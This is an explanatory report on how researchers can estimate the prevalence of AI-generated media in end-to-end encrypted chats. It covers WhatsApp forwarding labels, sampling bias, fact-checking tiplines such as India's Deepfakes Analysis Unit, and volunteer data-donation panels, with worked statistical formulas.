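# Measuring AI-generated media in end-to-end encrypted messaging

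## What end-to-end encryption hides and what there is to estimate

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. Much of the world's private conversation is now encrypted this way. Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025), in *Synopsis*, put WhatsApp at nearly three billion monthly users in 2024, and its 2022 market share at 97.1% in India and 98.9% in Brazil. Over the same few years, anyone with a phone has become able to make pictures, video, speech and text with generative AI, and some of that material ends up in private chats. Nobody outside a chat can look inside it, so researchers have to estimate the AI-generated share indirectly, from messages that users hand over, marks that AI tools leave in their output, or counts that software makes on the phones.

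### What the company cannot see, and what it can

The sender's phone encrypts each message before sending it, and only the recipient's phone holds the key to decrypt it. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, the keys change with every message, and the encryption covers photos, videos, voice messages and documents as well as text. A business can choose to have WhatsApp's owner, Meta, store its customers' messages or answer them with Meta's AI, and WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. Fact Crescendo's *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp* notes that cloud backups may also lack this protection unless the user turns on encrypted backup.

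WhatsApp users from Australia, Brazil, India and elsewhere have sued Meta, alleging that it can intercept, read and store WhatsApp chats, which Meta denies. A US federal judge dismissed their suit in July 2026 because the complaint gave too little detail on how its whistleblowers knew what they claimed to know. She let the plaintiffs amend it and refused to sanction them because the evidence did not fully rule out the allegation, according to CFi.CN's *Meta WhatsApp隐私案胜诉 法官驳回集体诉讼* (2026). By late September the amended complaint faced a second motion to dismiss, according to Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026). Everything that follows assumes that the encryption works as WhatsApp describes it.

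WhatsApp can still collect traffic data, meaning phone numbers, who messages whom and when, and internet addresses. It bans more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging based on behaviour alone, a figure it gave in Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*. It also receives content when a user reports a chat. The reporter's phone has already decrypted the messages, and it sends the last five to WhatsApp's moderators, as Beebom's *WhatsApp Clarifies Spam User Reports Do Not Undermine End-to-End Encryption* explains. Neither source shows what share of media is AI-generated, because traffic data does not reveal whether a video is synthetic and the reported chats are only those that someone complained about.

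### The forwarding label

WhatsApp users get one clue to how a message has travelled. Each message contains a hidden counter that goes up by one when somebody forwards it and keeps no record of earlier senders, according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*. When the counter reaches five, the recipient sees a double arrow and the words "forwarded many times", and can forward the message to only one chat at a time. BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp Is Now Letting Users Know When A Message Has Been Forwarded* reports that the company told users the count stays encrypted. The company evidently still receives some aggregate number, because it told Mozilla that messages with this label fell by over 70% after it introduced the one-chat limit in 2020.

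The label records the length of a forwarding chain, not how many people received the message. A party worker who sends the same video directly to 200 groups leaves the counter at zero or one in all of them, while a prayer passed from friend to friend gets the double arrow after reaching perhaps half a dozen people. Saving a file and sending it afresh also removes the label, and Brazilian fact-checkers told Poynter (2018) that people were doing this with images and videos. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups that anyone could join, and found that 59% of the duplicates of content labelled "forwarded many times" did not carry the label.

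The label also covers few messages. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a study of messages that Indian and Brazilian users donated, found that frequently forwarded content made up roughly 1% of the total in each country. A researcher who looked only at messages with the double arrow would miss most traffic, including many unlabeled copies of the labeled items.

### Which services encrypt by default

As of late 2026, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Signal encrypt personal chats end to end by default, as does iMessage between Apple devices. WhatsApp has done so since 2016 and Messenger since December 2023. Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in optional "secret chats". In May 2026, end-to-end encryption reached messages between iPhones and Android phones that use RCS, the successor to SMS (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*).

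Instagram went in the opposite direction. It had offered encrypted direct messages since 2021, but only to users who switched them on, and Meta removed the option on 8 May 2026, saying that very few people had used it. Meta can now read Instagram messages when it needs to, according to Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026). In November Meta added a separate Instagram app for private chats, described in its *Introducing Direct* (2026). GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) linked concerns about the app to the loss of the encrypted option. Meta could in principle draw a random sample of Instagram messages and count the AI-generated ones, but outside researchers still cannot do this unless Meta lets them.

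On any of these services, outsiders can ask the people in the chats for data. A recipient is one of the "ends" in end-to-end encryption, so her phone holds every message in readable form. She can agree to pass some on to a researcher, or to let software on the phone count them, without changing the encryption between phones. The difficulty is consent. Xiao and colleagues observe that the sender may never have agreed, and that no third party had access to the message before.

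### What an open channel allows

End-to-end encryption prevents researchers from sampling and reading messages as they can public web pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated how much newly published web text came from AI by sampling pages from the Internet Archive's index for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They balanced the sample by date of first archiving, file type, depth within the site and top-level domain so that heavily archived sites would not dominate. They took the longest paragraph from each page, excluded those that had fewer than 100 words or were not in English, and ran the rest through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. The detector classed up to 35% of new websites as written by AI or with its help by the first half of 2025, compared with zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

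The detector and the use of the Archive to represent the web are both open to dispute, but another team could repeat the procedure because it is known and draws on a known list. No such list exists for WhatsApp messages. Chat text is also often too short for a detector; Dolezal and colleagues call detection intractable in some contexts, such as very short text.

Even when posts are public, an estimate may cover only some of them. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 91,452 posts on X that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes, and classed 5.06% of them as containing AI-generated content. That figure covers only misleading posts that somebody noticed and annotated, so the share among all posts on X could be higher or lower.

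### What counts as AI-generated

Some items are made entirely by a model, such as a picture generated from a typed prompt or a voice note in a cloned voice. Others are partly synthetic, such as real footage of a minister with an invented soundtrack or a genuine photograph with one face swapped for another. AI-edited items are harder to classify. Someone may have used an AI tool to remove a passer-by, sharpen a blurred document or correct the grammar of an announcement, and many phone cameras apply machine learning to every picture they take. A definition that included all of these edits would count almost every recent photograph as AI-generated, which would make the estimate useless.

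The choice of what to count as AI-generated can easily affect an estimate more than any refinement in sampling. The 35% for new websites combines two of the detector's three classes, text written by AI and text written by a person with AI help, and the share for the first class alone is smaller. If a collection of 100,000 items contains 4,000 that are wholly or partly synthetic, the prevalence is 4%. If the count also includes 6,000 real photographs that their owners retouched with AI, the prevalence is 10%. Two surveys of the same collection could therefore report 4% and 10% because they used different definitions.

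### Three meanings of prevalence

Prevalence here means the share of items or deliveries that are AI-generated, or the share of people who receive AI-generated media. An item is one distinct picture, video or recording, counted once however often people send it. A delivery is one arrival of an item on one person's phone. An item is AI-generated if a model made all of it or a part that changes what it shows. In an imaginary network, 10,000 users receive 1,000,000 deliveries of 100,000 distinct items in one month. Of these items, 4,000 are AI-generated. They account for 20,000 deliveries, and 3,500 users receive at least one, so prevalence is 4% of items, 2% of deliveries and 35% of users.

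| What the share is of | Calculation | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4,000 ÷ 100,000 | 4% |
| Deliveries | 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Users who received at least one | 3,500 ÷ 10,000 | 35% |

(The 35% in the last row has nothing to do with the 35% of websites; the numbers merely coincide.)

All three figures are correct, but they could lead to very different headlines. The share of items is double the share of deliveries because an AI-generated item in this network reaches five phones on average, and any other item about ten. The share of items is the useful figure for studying what people make and circulate. The share of deliveries describes the traffic, and the share of users describes how many people have received any AI-generated media. The share of users depends heavily on the period measured. Over a year it can only rise, even if the traffic never changes, because a user who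 received one AI-generated video in March stays in the count.

The share of AI-generated media also depends on whether the denominator is media or all messages. About half of the messages in the *WhatsApp Explorer* data were text. If the imaginary users also exchanged a million text messages, AI-generated media would still be 2% of media deliveries but only 1% of all messages.

If the 20,000 AI-generated deliveries had been spread among users at random, an average of two each, about 86% of users would have received at least one. In the network only 35% did, and they received nearly six each on average. Some people are in groups where such material is common, but most are not. AI-generated media is probably clustered in real chats too, which makes sampling them harder.

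### Selection bias and the design effect

Selection bias arises when the chance that something enters the sample is related to whether it is AI-generated. Suppose that a tenth of the network's deliveries, 100,000, go to public groups that a researcher can join, and that 6,000 of those are AI-generated. Her estimate will be 6%, against a true 2%. Collecting every message in those groups for the whole month will not help, since she will merely become very sure of 6%. For large samples the size of the error is approximately

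bias = Cov(π, y) ÷ mean(π)

where π is each delivery's chance of entering the sample and y is 1 if it is AI-generated and 0 if not. Here the covariance is 0.004 and the mean chance is 0.1, which gives the four points of error. The formula contains no sample size. To remove the bias a researcher has to know the chances π, at least relative to one another, and weight by them, or else make them unrelated to y. For public WhatsApp groups neither is easy. Most messages on the service go to individuals or small private groups, and Xiao and colleagues think it likely that people in public groups hold back because strangers are watching.

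Clustering causes a different kind of trouble, which leaves the estimate centred on the right value but makes it less precise. Messages from one group resemble each other, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the variance of the estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items taken from each group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when items in a group are no more alike than items anywhere and 1 when they are all the same. The formula follows from adding up the variance of an average. Each item contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other items from its group.

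With 20 items per group and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so a sample of 10,000 items from 500 groups carries as much information as about 2,100 independent items. For a true share of 4%, this widens the 95% margin of error from about 0.4 percentage points to about 0.8. Taking ten times as many messages from the same 500 groups barely helps, because the design effect rises to 40.8 and the 100,000 items are equivalent to about 2,450 independent ones. Taking five messages from each of 2,000 groups keeps the total at 10,000 but is equivalent to about 5,600 independent items. It is therefore better to recruit more groups and read fewer messages in each, although finding a willing member of a new group is usually the expensive part.

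Every method of measuring AI-generated media in encrypted chats needs a sample whose bias is absent or known, and nobody can get one by drawing at random from a list. The method must also label each item correctly, which a good sample doesn't make easier. Drolsbach and Pröllochs asked three trained assistants to judge 400 posts from X. Each post came with a written note explaining why it was misleading, which a picture sent in a family chat would not have, but the assistants still agreed with one another only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

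## Tiplines: what people choose to report

A tipline is an account to which users forward suspicious messages for checking. It lets fact-checkers see material from private chats, which they cannot search. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) reports that WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on its service by late 2021. A tipline holds only messages that someone doubted and chose to forward, so the AI-generated share of its contents can be many times the share in ordinary chats.

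### From a doubtful message to an answer

During India's 2019 general election, a picture of a "leaked" government circular about a terrorist plot spread on WhatsApp. At least 60 people forwarded it to a tipline that PROTO, an Indian media company, had set up for the election. The circular turned out to be old and taken out of context.

A user who doubts such a picture forwards it to the tipline's number. Software then looks for earlier copies. These are seldom identical, because phones recompress pictures and people crop them or add captions, so researchers compare perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same after such changes. Kazemi and colleagues used a hash called PDQ and treated two images as similar if their hashes differed in fewer than 31 bits. For text, they used a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped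 messages with nearly identical lists. A journalist inspected 559 of these text groups and found 98% of them coherent.

If fact-checkers have already checked an item, the user who sent it gets the answer immediately. Otherwise a person has to check it using government records, experts or other credible sources, rate it and send the user the result. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) found that this took 2.92 days on average from the first tip to the published fact-check, and that fact-checkers finished about 94% of claims within four days. Some users soon wrote again to ask where their answer was.

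Grouping also changes what a tipline's figures measure. The 2019 tipline received 48,978 images, which came to 34,655 distinct files and, after grouping, 23,597 separate pictures. The AI-generated share could be calculated out of the 48,978 submissions, where a picture that 60 people sent counts 60 times, or out of the 23,597 separate pictures, where it counts once.

### The 2019 Indian election

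PROTO advertised its number in the press and on Facebook and asked people to forward anything potentially misleading about the election. From March to June 2019 it received 157,995 messages. Kazemi and colleagues compared these with the about 669,000 text messages and 1.3 million images posted over the same four months in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed Indian politics. Garimella and another researcher had monitored those groups for an earlier study.

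Of the images that members had shared more than 100 times in the groups, 67% also reached the tipline. For text messages the figure was 23%. Images with fewer shares were much less likely to turn up, and a simple model shows why. If each recipient independently has a small chance q of reporting an item, and the item reaches d phones, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^d

If q is 1 in 10,000, an item that reaches 100 phones has a 1% chance of being reported to the tipline. The chance is about 10% at 1,000 phones and 63% at 10,000. A tipline can therefore receive most of the widely shared items even though hardly anybody who sees them reports them. For the same reason, its collection of distinct items over-represents popular ones. AI-generated items in the previous section's imaginary network reach half as many phones as other items, so they would be under-represented on popularity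 alone.

Tiplines can also give early warning. Among images found both on the tipline and in the monitored groups, about half reached the tipline first, compared with around 80% of the tenth most shared in the groups. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these early images had already been passing between individuals or in smaller private groups. On average, half of the tips about the same claim arrived within five hours, and 90% within 128 hours. A new deepfake that catches on ought to produce a burst of near-identical tips on the same day.

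How much time this gives fact-checkers is less clear. For items found in both the tipline and the groups, only 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the first tip. Most of the sharing the researchers could see had already happened by then, and a fact-check would take another day or more to write.

Only 25% of the tipline's 23,597 pictures matched anything in the public groups. The others were presumably circulating in small groups and one-to-one chats, which carry most WhatsApp traffic and which outside researchers cannot observe.

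None of these percentages is an estimate of prevalence. The 67% is the share of popular political images that a tipline caught in an election season, before generative AI was in common use. Researchers would need a new comparison of the same kind to know whether tiplines catch popular AI-generated videos equally well.

### Who writes in, and about what

Shahi and Hale studied the tiplines of six Indian fact-checking organisations during the state elections of 2021, which coincided with the country's second wave of COVID-19. They looked at text tips in English, Hindi and Telugu that fact-checkers had handled between March and May, and ended up with 580 claims from 451 users. Only 143 of the claims were about elections, while 215 were about COVID-19 and the rest were about other topics, from bank fraud to school holidays.

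Fact-checkers had rated 105 of the claims false, 33 partially false and 58 true. The other 384, about two-thirds, had ratings such as "out of scope", "inconclusive" or "please send more". People asked what the capital of India was, or wanted somebody to talk to. The AI-generated share of tips depends heavily on whether the denominator includes these 384. If 30 items in a collection of this size and mix were AI-generated, they would make up 5% of all 580 claims but 15% of the 196 with a verdict.

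A small share of users also sends much of the material. In the 2021 data, 59 users (13% of the total) sent 189 of the 580 claims. No user had claims checked by more than one of the six organisations, and Shahi and Hale infer that each organisation has its own audience. A tipline's contents therefore reflect the habits and languages of its audience. In 2019 PROTO had advertised most heavily in Hindi and English, and 82% of the distinct messages containing a checkable claim were in those two languages. Separate audiences also complicate the use of capture-recapture, which would estimate what all the tiplines missed from the overlap between them.

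It is harder to see what people leave out, but a WhatsApp tipline run around Brazil's 2018 presidential election gives a hint. Comprova, a project of 24 newsrooms, received 105,078 messages on it in 12 weeks. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos found few classic memes with large captions among them, and thought this might be because a joke or slogan doesn't claim to be true, so there is nothing to debunk. None of the 200 most-shared images was about gender, abortion or gun laws, although the press had written a great deal about "culture war" rumours. Burgos could not tell whether users had found such messages too silly to send or had never received them because they circulated only among people who didn't write to fact-checkers. Either way, a researcher with only the tipline data would have concluded that such messages hardly existed.

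The same would apply to many AI-generated pictures. Few people would ask a journalist to verify a synthetic sunset with a good-morning greeting, because it contains no factual claim. It is still AI-generated and belongs in any estimate of prevalence.

### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

One tipline is specifically for material that users suspect is synthetic. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a coalition of Indian fact-checkers, opened the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024, a few weeks before voting began in that year's general election. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) announced the company's partnership with the alliance and invited users to forward audio notes and videos. The unit now belongs to the Trusted Information Alliance, according to BOOM's *The X Accounts Distorting India's Reality Online Through AI-Powered Fakes*.

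Raina, who heads the Unit, describes its procedure in *Year of elections*. A bot asks the user, in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, to share the file. Staff review every file and run several detection tools on any they suspect contains an element of AI. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, the Unit sends the file to outside forensic and detection experts. It then publishes a report on its website and sends the report to the user. Misinformation Combat Alliance developers have published the Unit's software, which includes an engine for searching and clustering similar media.

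The Unit sorts files into deepfakes, "cheapfakes" made with basic editing software, manipulated media and AI-generated media. Some of the cheapfakes had AI voices over ordinary footage. During the 2024 election, the Unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos with a synthetic soundtrack. Such soundtracks are also the hardest to confirm, because detection tools do badly on speech mixed with music or background noise. The rule of three tools protects the Unit against a single tool's mistakes, but a cloned voice behind loud music may be flagged by fewer than three and never reach the experts.

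Raina says only that the Unit received "hundreds" of unique audio and video files in its first months, excluding images. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) gives no newer total. It describes how Tattle, an Indian group that builds tools against harmful content, has since organised the Unit's records for public release. Tattle also found that detection tools can contradict one another. The records should be useful for studying who makes deepfakes of whom and with what techniques. Even exact totals would not give the prevalence of AI-generated media, because the Unit asks people for suspected fakes, so the AI-generated share of its files only measures how often those suspicions are right.

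### The reporting ratio

A general tipline, which takes any doubtful message, has the same problem in a milder form, and a short formula shows how large the distortion can be. Let π be the prevalence of AI-generated media among deliveries. Let q be the chance that a recipient reports an ordinary item when it arrives, and let r be the reporting ratio, which is how many times likelier she is to report an AI-generated one. Out of N deliveries, Nπ are AI-generated and lead to Nπrq reports. The other N(1 − π) lead to N(1 − π)q reports. The AI-generated share of the tipline, T, is the first number divided by the sum of both. N and q appear in every term and cancel:

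T = rπ ÷ (rπ + 1 − π)

In the imaginary network, 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 deliveries are AI-generated, so the prevalence, π, is 2%. Suppose users report 1 in 1,000 ordinary deliveries and 12 in 1,000 AI-generated ones. The tipline then receives 980 ordinary tips and 240 AI-generated ones, so the AI-generated share of tips, T, is about 20%, roughly ten times the prevalence.

Suppose a deepfake of a minister leads the news for a week, and users become twice as likely to report AI-generated items. The tipline now receives 480 of them, while the number of other items stays at 980, so T rises to 33%. A newspaper could report that AI fakes had surged by two-thirds, even though the content of the chats had not changed.

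Solving the formula for prevalence gives

π = T ÷ (T + r(1 − T))

so a tipline share of 20% means a prevalence of 20% if r is 1, about 8% if r is 3, 2% if r is 12 and 0.5% if r is 50. Nothing inside the tipline can show which of these is right. More tips will not help either, because q has cancelled out. To find r, a researcher needs some other source that shows what people received and did not report, such as messages donated by a panel.

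A tipline's trend is a little more trustworthy than its level, since a constant r would drop out of any comparison over time. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

T ÷ (1 − T) = r × π ÷ (1 − π)

If the odds on the left double while r stays constant, the odds of a delivery being AI-generated have also doubled, whatever the value of r. But r probably changes with the news, the tipline's advertising and the quality of the fakes. News coverage of deepfakes does not necessarily raise r, because people also begin to doubt real footage. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, describes how India's national security adviser dismissed a viral clip of himself as a deepfake, although it came from a lecture he had given in 2014. If publicity doubles the reporting of both genuine and synthetic videos, the tipline receives more reports but r is unchanged.

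### What fact-checkers publish

Most published figures are further removed from the chats, because fact-checkers choose which tips to investigate and publish. If editors are twice as likely to take up an AI-generated tip as any other, the effect is the same as doubling the reporting ratio r, and the published share in the example is 33% instead of 20%. Editors have reasons to prefer such tips, since a deepfake of a minister makes a better story than a false claim about gas prices. They may also avoid them when the detection tools disagree.

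Fact-checkers also look for material on open social media, so their output is a poor guide to what circulates on WhatsApp. In the 2019 comparison, only 12 of 119 clusters of popular text messages from the public WhatsApp groups matched any Indian fact-check of the period. Kazemi and colleagues suspected that this reliance on Facebook and Twitter was the reason.

With those reservations, the figures have risen steeply. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM classed 8.35% of the content it debunked as AI-generated in 2024 and 20.5% in 2025 (Chowdhury, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The Brazilian agency Lupa recorded a 308% increase in cases over the same period (Agência Brasil, *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025*, 2026). Alt News had far fewer cases, but its count also multiplied.

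| Fact-checker | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BOOM, India (Chowdhury) | 108 (8.35%) | 219 of 1,067 (20.5%) |
| Lupa, Brazil (Agência Brasil) | 39 (4.6%) | 159 (25%) |
| Alt News, India (Alt News) | 7 | 39 |

The percentages rose partly because the total number of fact-checks fell. BOOM's 108 AI cases at 8.35% imply about 1,290 fact-checks in 2024, so its total fell by roughly a sixth in 2025 while its AI cases doubled. Lupa's figures imply a drop from about 850 checks to about 640. Its AI cases grew fourfold, but their share of its checks grew more than fivefold.

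Single events also have a large effect on counts this small. BOOM attributes 45 of its 219 cases to a campaign of deepfakes against prominent Indians, much of it after the military clash with Pakistan in May 2025. Another 78 were "AI slop", low-effort synthetic content made to attract clicks, including pictures of celebrities at a Hindu festival they never attended. In the odds form of the formula, BOOM's rise is a factor of 2.8 and Lupa's is a factor of nearly 7. Each factor combines any change in prevalence with changes in what users doubted and what editors chose to check, and the published counts are not enough to separate them.

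The share of misinformation checked by Lupa that spread on WhatsApp fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, as more came from services such as TikTok and Kwai. Lupa took this as a sign that false content had spread to more platforms, not that there was less of it on WhatsApp. A rise in the AI-generated share of what Lupa checks is therefore weaker evidence about encrypted chats than it would have been a year earlier.

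The 2026 figures suggest that the climb may have slowed, at least in Europe. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counts the articles published by a network of fact-checkers every month. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) covers 1,605 articles by 38 organisations in December 2025. Of these, 252 concerned content created or manipulated with AI, nearly 16% and a record at the time, according to the French edition of the same brief (EDMO, 2026). By the summer the share was 15%, or 210 of 1,361 articles, up four percentage points, or about a third, from May. EDMO's monthly report (2026) attributed that rise to a fashion for AI-made "fan cams" during the men's football World Cup.

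In Brazil, Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). This count has no denominator, and detection tools often failed to identify the material, so there may well have been more. All these counts cover published checks or viral cases. None is a share of the messages that users sent to a tipline, which would at least remove the effect of editors' choices.

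### Fakes that nobody doubts

A tipline depends on users suspecting what they see, so it may catch clumsy fakes and miss convincing ones. Evidence for this is bound to be thin, because nobody has a list of the fakes that no one noticed. The same problem affects other collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) presents a set of media for testing detectors, made up of items that users of social media or of the detection site TrueMedia.org flagged as possibly AI-manipulated. The paper describes the set as directly representative of the deepfakes that people encounter, but the set can represent only those that somebody suspected.

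The objection is weaker for items that spread widely. Users can report a video without noticing a flaw in it. They may find the claim surprising or want to check it before passing it on, which is presumably how 58 true claims came to be among those that Shahi and Hale studied. In November 2025, a 15-second clip that seemed to be CCTV footage of a tiger dragging a man away went viral in India. Many viewers believed it was real, but others asked Alt News to verify it through its WhatsApp helpline, and it proved to be AI-generated. By the model above, if a fake is so convincing that only 1 recipient in 100,000 questions it, it still has a 63% chance of reaching a tipline once it has been on 100,000 phones.

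The objection holds for items with small audiences. A cloned voice asking a grandmother for money reaches only her phone, and if she believes it, nobody will report it. People may also not know there is anyone to ask. In Sudan, where researchers regard WhatsApp groups as incubators of deepfakes, fact-checks reach far fewer people than the fakes do, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026).

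The formula still holds when some fakes go unreported, because r is an average over all AI-generated items. If half of them are never reported and recipients are 12 times as likely to report the other half as an ordinary item, then r is 6, and at a prevalence of 2% the tipline share is 11%. Unreported fakes are a more serious problem for measuring trends. As image and video models improve, more of their output will go unquestioned, and r will fall. If prevalence doubled from 2% to 4% while r fell from 12 to 6, the tipline share would stay at 20%, and anyone watching only the tipline would conclude that prevalence had not changed.

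## Volunteer panels: messages donated by users

A volunteer panel is a group of users who agree to share messages from their own chats with researchers, a practice also called data donation. Unlike a tipline, which receives only messages that somebody doubted, a panel also collects those that nobody questioned, so a synthetic good-morning picture counts as much as a deepfake of a minister. However, researchers must persuade people to open their chats to strangers, and most people decline.

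### From a home visit to an anonymised copy

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and Simon Chauchard of University Carlos III in Madrid built a tool that lets WhatsApp users donate their messages, and tried it in India and Brazil. *WhatsApp Explorer* describes their procedure. A research associate from a local survey firm visits a person, explains the study and hands over a flyer with a hotline number and instructions for withdrawing. People who agree open WhatsApp on their own phones and scan a QR code on the associate's tablet, as they would to use WhatsApp on a computer. The researchers prefer visits partly because the QR code needs a second screen, which many people in these countries lack, and partly because people trust a visitor more than a website. In *Data Donation on Social Media*, Garimella (2025) writes that the connection runs through an open-source library that reverse-engineers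 WhatsApp's web version, and warns that platforms can cut off such access abruptly.

The tablet then shows a list of the donor's groups. The software has already ticked every group with more than four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. Nobody can select other groups or one-to-one chats. Garimella and Chauchard chose the threshold of four because a nuclear family often has two parents and two children. The donor can untick any group she wants to keep private. She then decides whether to give the past two months of messages, the next two months, or both.

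The messages go straight to the researchers' server, so the associate never sees them. A Google service replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses in the text with random tokens, and the team later deletes the key that could reverse this. Other software blurs faces and car number plates in pictures and videos, and the team then deletes the originals. Staff check by hand for anything the software missed. The donor answers a short questionnaire about herself and up to five of her groups, including some that she withheld, and receives a small reward such as phone credit within a few weeks. After two months the software disconnects her account.

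Collecting messages from both before and after the visit also helps researchers check whether observation altered the chats. A donor who knows that researchers are watching may post differently or leave a group that embarrasses her, but she cannot change what arrived before the visit. A sudden change between the two periods would be a sign of this effect.

### Who agrees to donate

In August 2023 Garimella and Chauchard tried to recruit donors by random sampling in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India. They meant to contact 800 people but stopped after six days, because the share who donated never passed 15%, even with relatively large payments. More than half of the people they contacted could not have donated, since they had no smartphone, had no mobile data at the time or hardly used WhatsApp. A rate of 15% among everyone contacted would therefore be above 30% among those able to take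 part. Young men donated at almost three times the overall rate.

In Brazil, the researchers added questions to two existing random-sample surveys. After hearing an explanation of the protocol and payment, 25% of 426 people in a fairly affluent southern city pledged to donate, as did 18.3% of 999 people in a poorer northern state. Among the northerners active in eligible groups, 35% pledged. Fewer people would probably have actually donated.

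Quota recruitment was the approach that worked. In September 2023, 35 local associates in one Indian district each tried to recruit about ten donors near their own homes, with fixed quotas for different kinds of people. They recruited 379 users, who donated 1,094 groups, at a fraction of the cost of random sampling. The same method in a large Brazilian city produced 201 users and 792 groups. Nobody recorded how many people the associates had asked, so the consent rates are unknown. Garimella and Chauchard assume they were low, though higher than strangers from a survey firm would have achieved.

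*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) describes a later, larger panel in Uttar Pradesh. A survey team drew ten districts at random and ten villages in each, then recruited users until it had filled census-based quotas for age, caste and religion. It did not try to balance men and women. Between October 2023 and June 2024, 3,500 users donated data from 5,953 groups, containing about 5.16 million messages. Researchers can also ask members of an existing survey panel to donate, as ODISSEI's *assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data* proposes for the Dutch LISS panel.

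Quotas make donors resemble the population in age or caste. They do nothing about differences between people who say yes and people of the same age and caste who say no. If w is the share of people who donate, the error from refusals is

bias = (1 − w) × (AI share among donors − AI share among refusers)

If 3% of the media that donors receive is AI-generated, against 2% for people who refuse to donate, a panel with a 15% donation rate will give an estimate of the overall share that is 0.85 percentage points too high. Raising the donation rate to 35% reduces the error only to 0.65 points. A higher donation rate helps, but any difference between what the two groups receive matters more, and researchers cannot measure that difference from the panel's data alone.

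Garimella and Chauchard expect continuing difficulty getting messages from groups such as rebel armies and vigilantes. In interviews for *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), almost all participants strongly opposed sharing members' messages about politics or health. Those interviews were about letting Meta's chatbot read a group's messages to draft its rules, so people might be more or less willing to share with a university. Users surveyed for *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) preferred collection methods that gave them more control. That control can raise participation, but it also lets donors leave out the groups a researcher may most want to see.

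### How much of a donor's chats the panel receives

In the two pilots, the software's own rules excluded far more than the donors did.

| Average per donor | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chats | 140 | 171 |
| Groups with more than two members | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Groups that passed the size and activity rules | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Groups donated | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The rules removed about four-fifths of the groups in both countries. Donors then withheld roughly 13% of the remaining groups in India and 23% in Brazil. The percentages are approximate because the pilots' totals imply slightly more groups per donor than the averages. Many of the excluded groups were nearly silent and would have added few messages, but the rules also excluded family groups of four, which can be very busy.

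*WhatsApp Explorer* takes the high share of eligible groups donated as a sign that donors were not very selective. That is reasonable, but the withheld groups could still change the estimate. If AI-generated media made up 2% of the media in donated groups and 6% in withheld ones, and every group shared the same amount of media, the true share across eligible groups would be about 2.5% in India and 2.9% in Brazil. Researchers can partly check for this by using the questionnaire about withheld groups to learn whether they are mostly political or mostly family groups.

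Donors also differ in how much they can give. Those aged 18 to 24 donated about 1.6 groups each, and older people generally donated more. In India, upper-caste and Hindu donors had more large, active groups than lower-caste and Muslim donors. If the panel has the right mix of people, these differences don't bias an estimate of the share of deliveries, because people who receive more should count for more. An estimate of the share of people exposed has to count each donor once.

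### The chance that a panel sees an item

Suppose that a panel's groups are a random 0.5% of all groups. The chance that it sees an item circulating in g groups follows the same formula as the chance of a tipline report, with groups in place of phones:

chance of being seen = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^g

An item shared in 10 groups has a 4.9% chance of appearing in the panel, and an item shared in 1,000 groups has a 99.3% chance. The panel will therefore include nearly every very popular item and miss most of the rest. Liu and colleagues estimate that they covered roughly 2% of groups in the villages they sampled, which would raise the chance for an item in 10 groups to about 18%. Their coverage of the whole state, which has over 220 million people, was much lower.

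A panel that misses some items can still give an unbiased estimate of the share of deliveries that are AI-generated. In the imaginary network, a random panel of 100 users would receive about 10,000 deliveries in a month, of which about 200 would be AI-generated, matching the true share of 2%. If the researcher counted distinct items instead, she would again get about 2%, but the true share of items is 4%, because AI-generated items are shared less widely and are about half as likely as other items to appear in the panel. To estimate the share of items correctly, she would have to weight each item by one divided by its chance of appearing, which means first estimating how far it spread.

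### The five-group rule

Privacy protection further limits what researchers can see. WhatsApp Explorer blurs the faces in a picture or video unless the item appears in at least five donated groups and the research team finds no personal data in it. An item found in five separate groups is unlikely to be a family photograph. With this setting, only about 1% of the content in the pilots counted as viral and so could be left unblurred.

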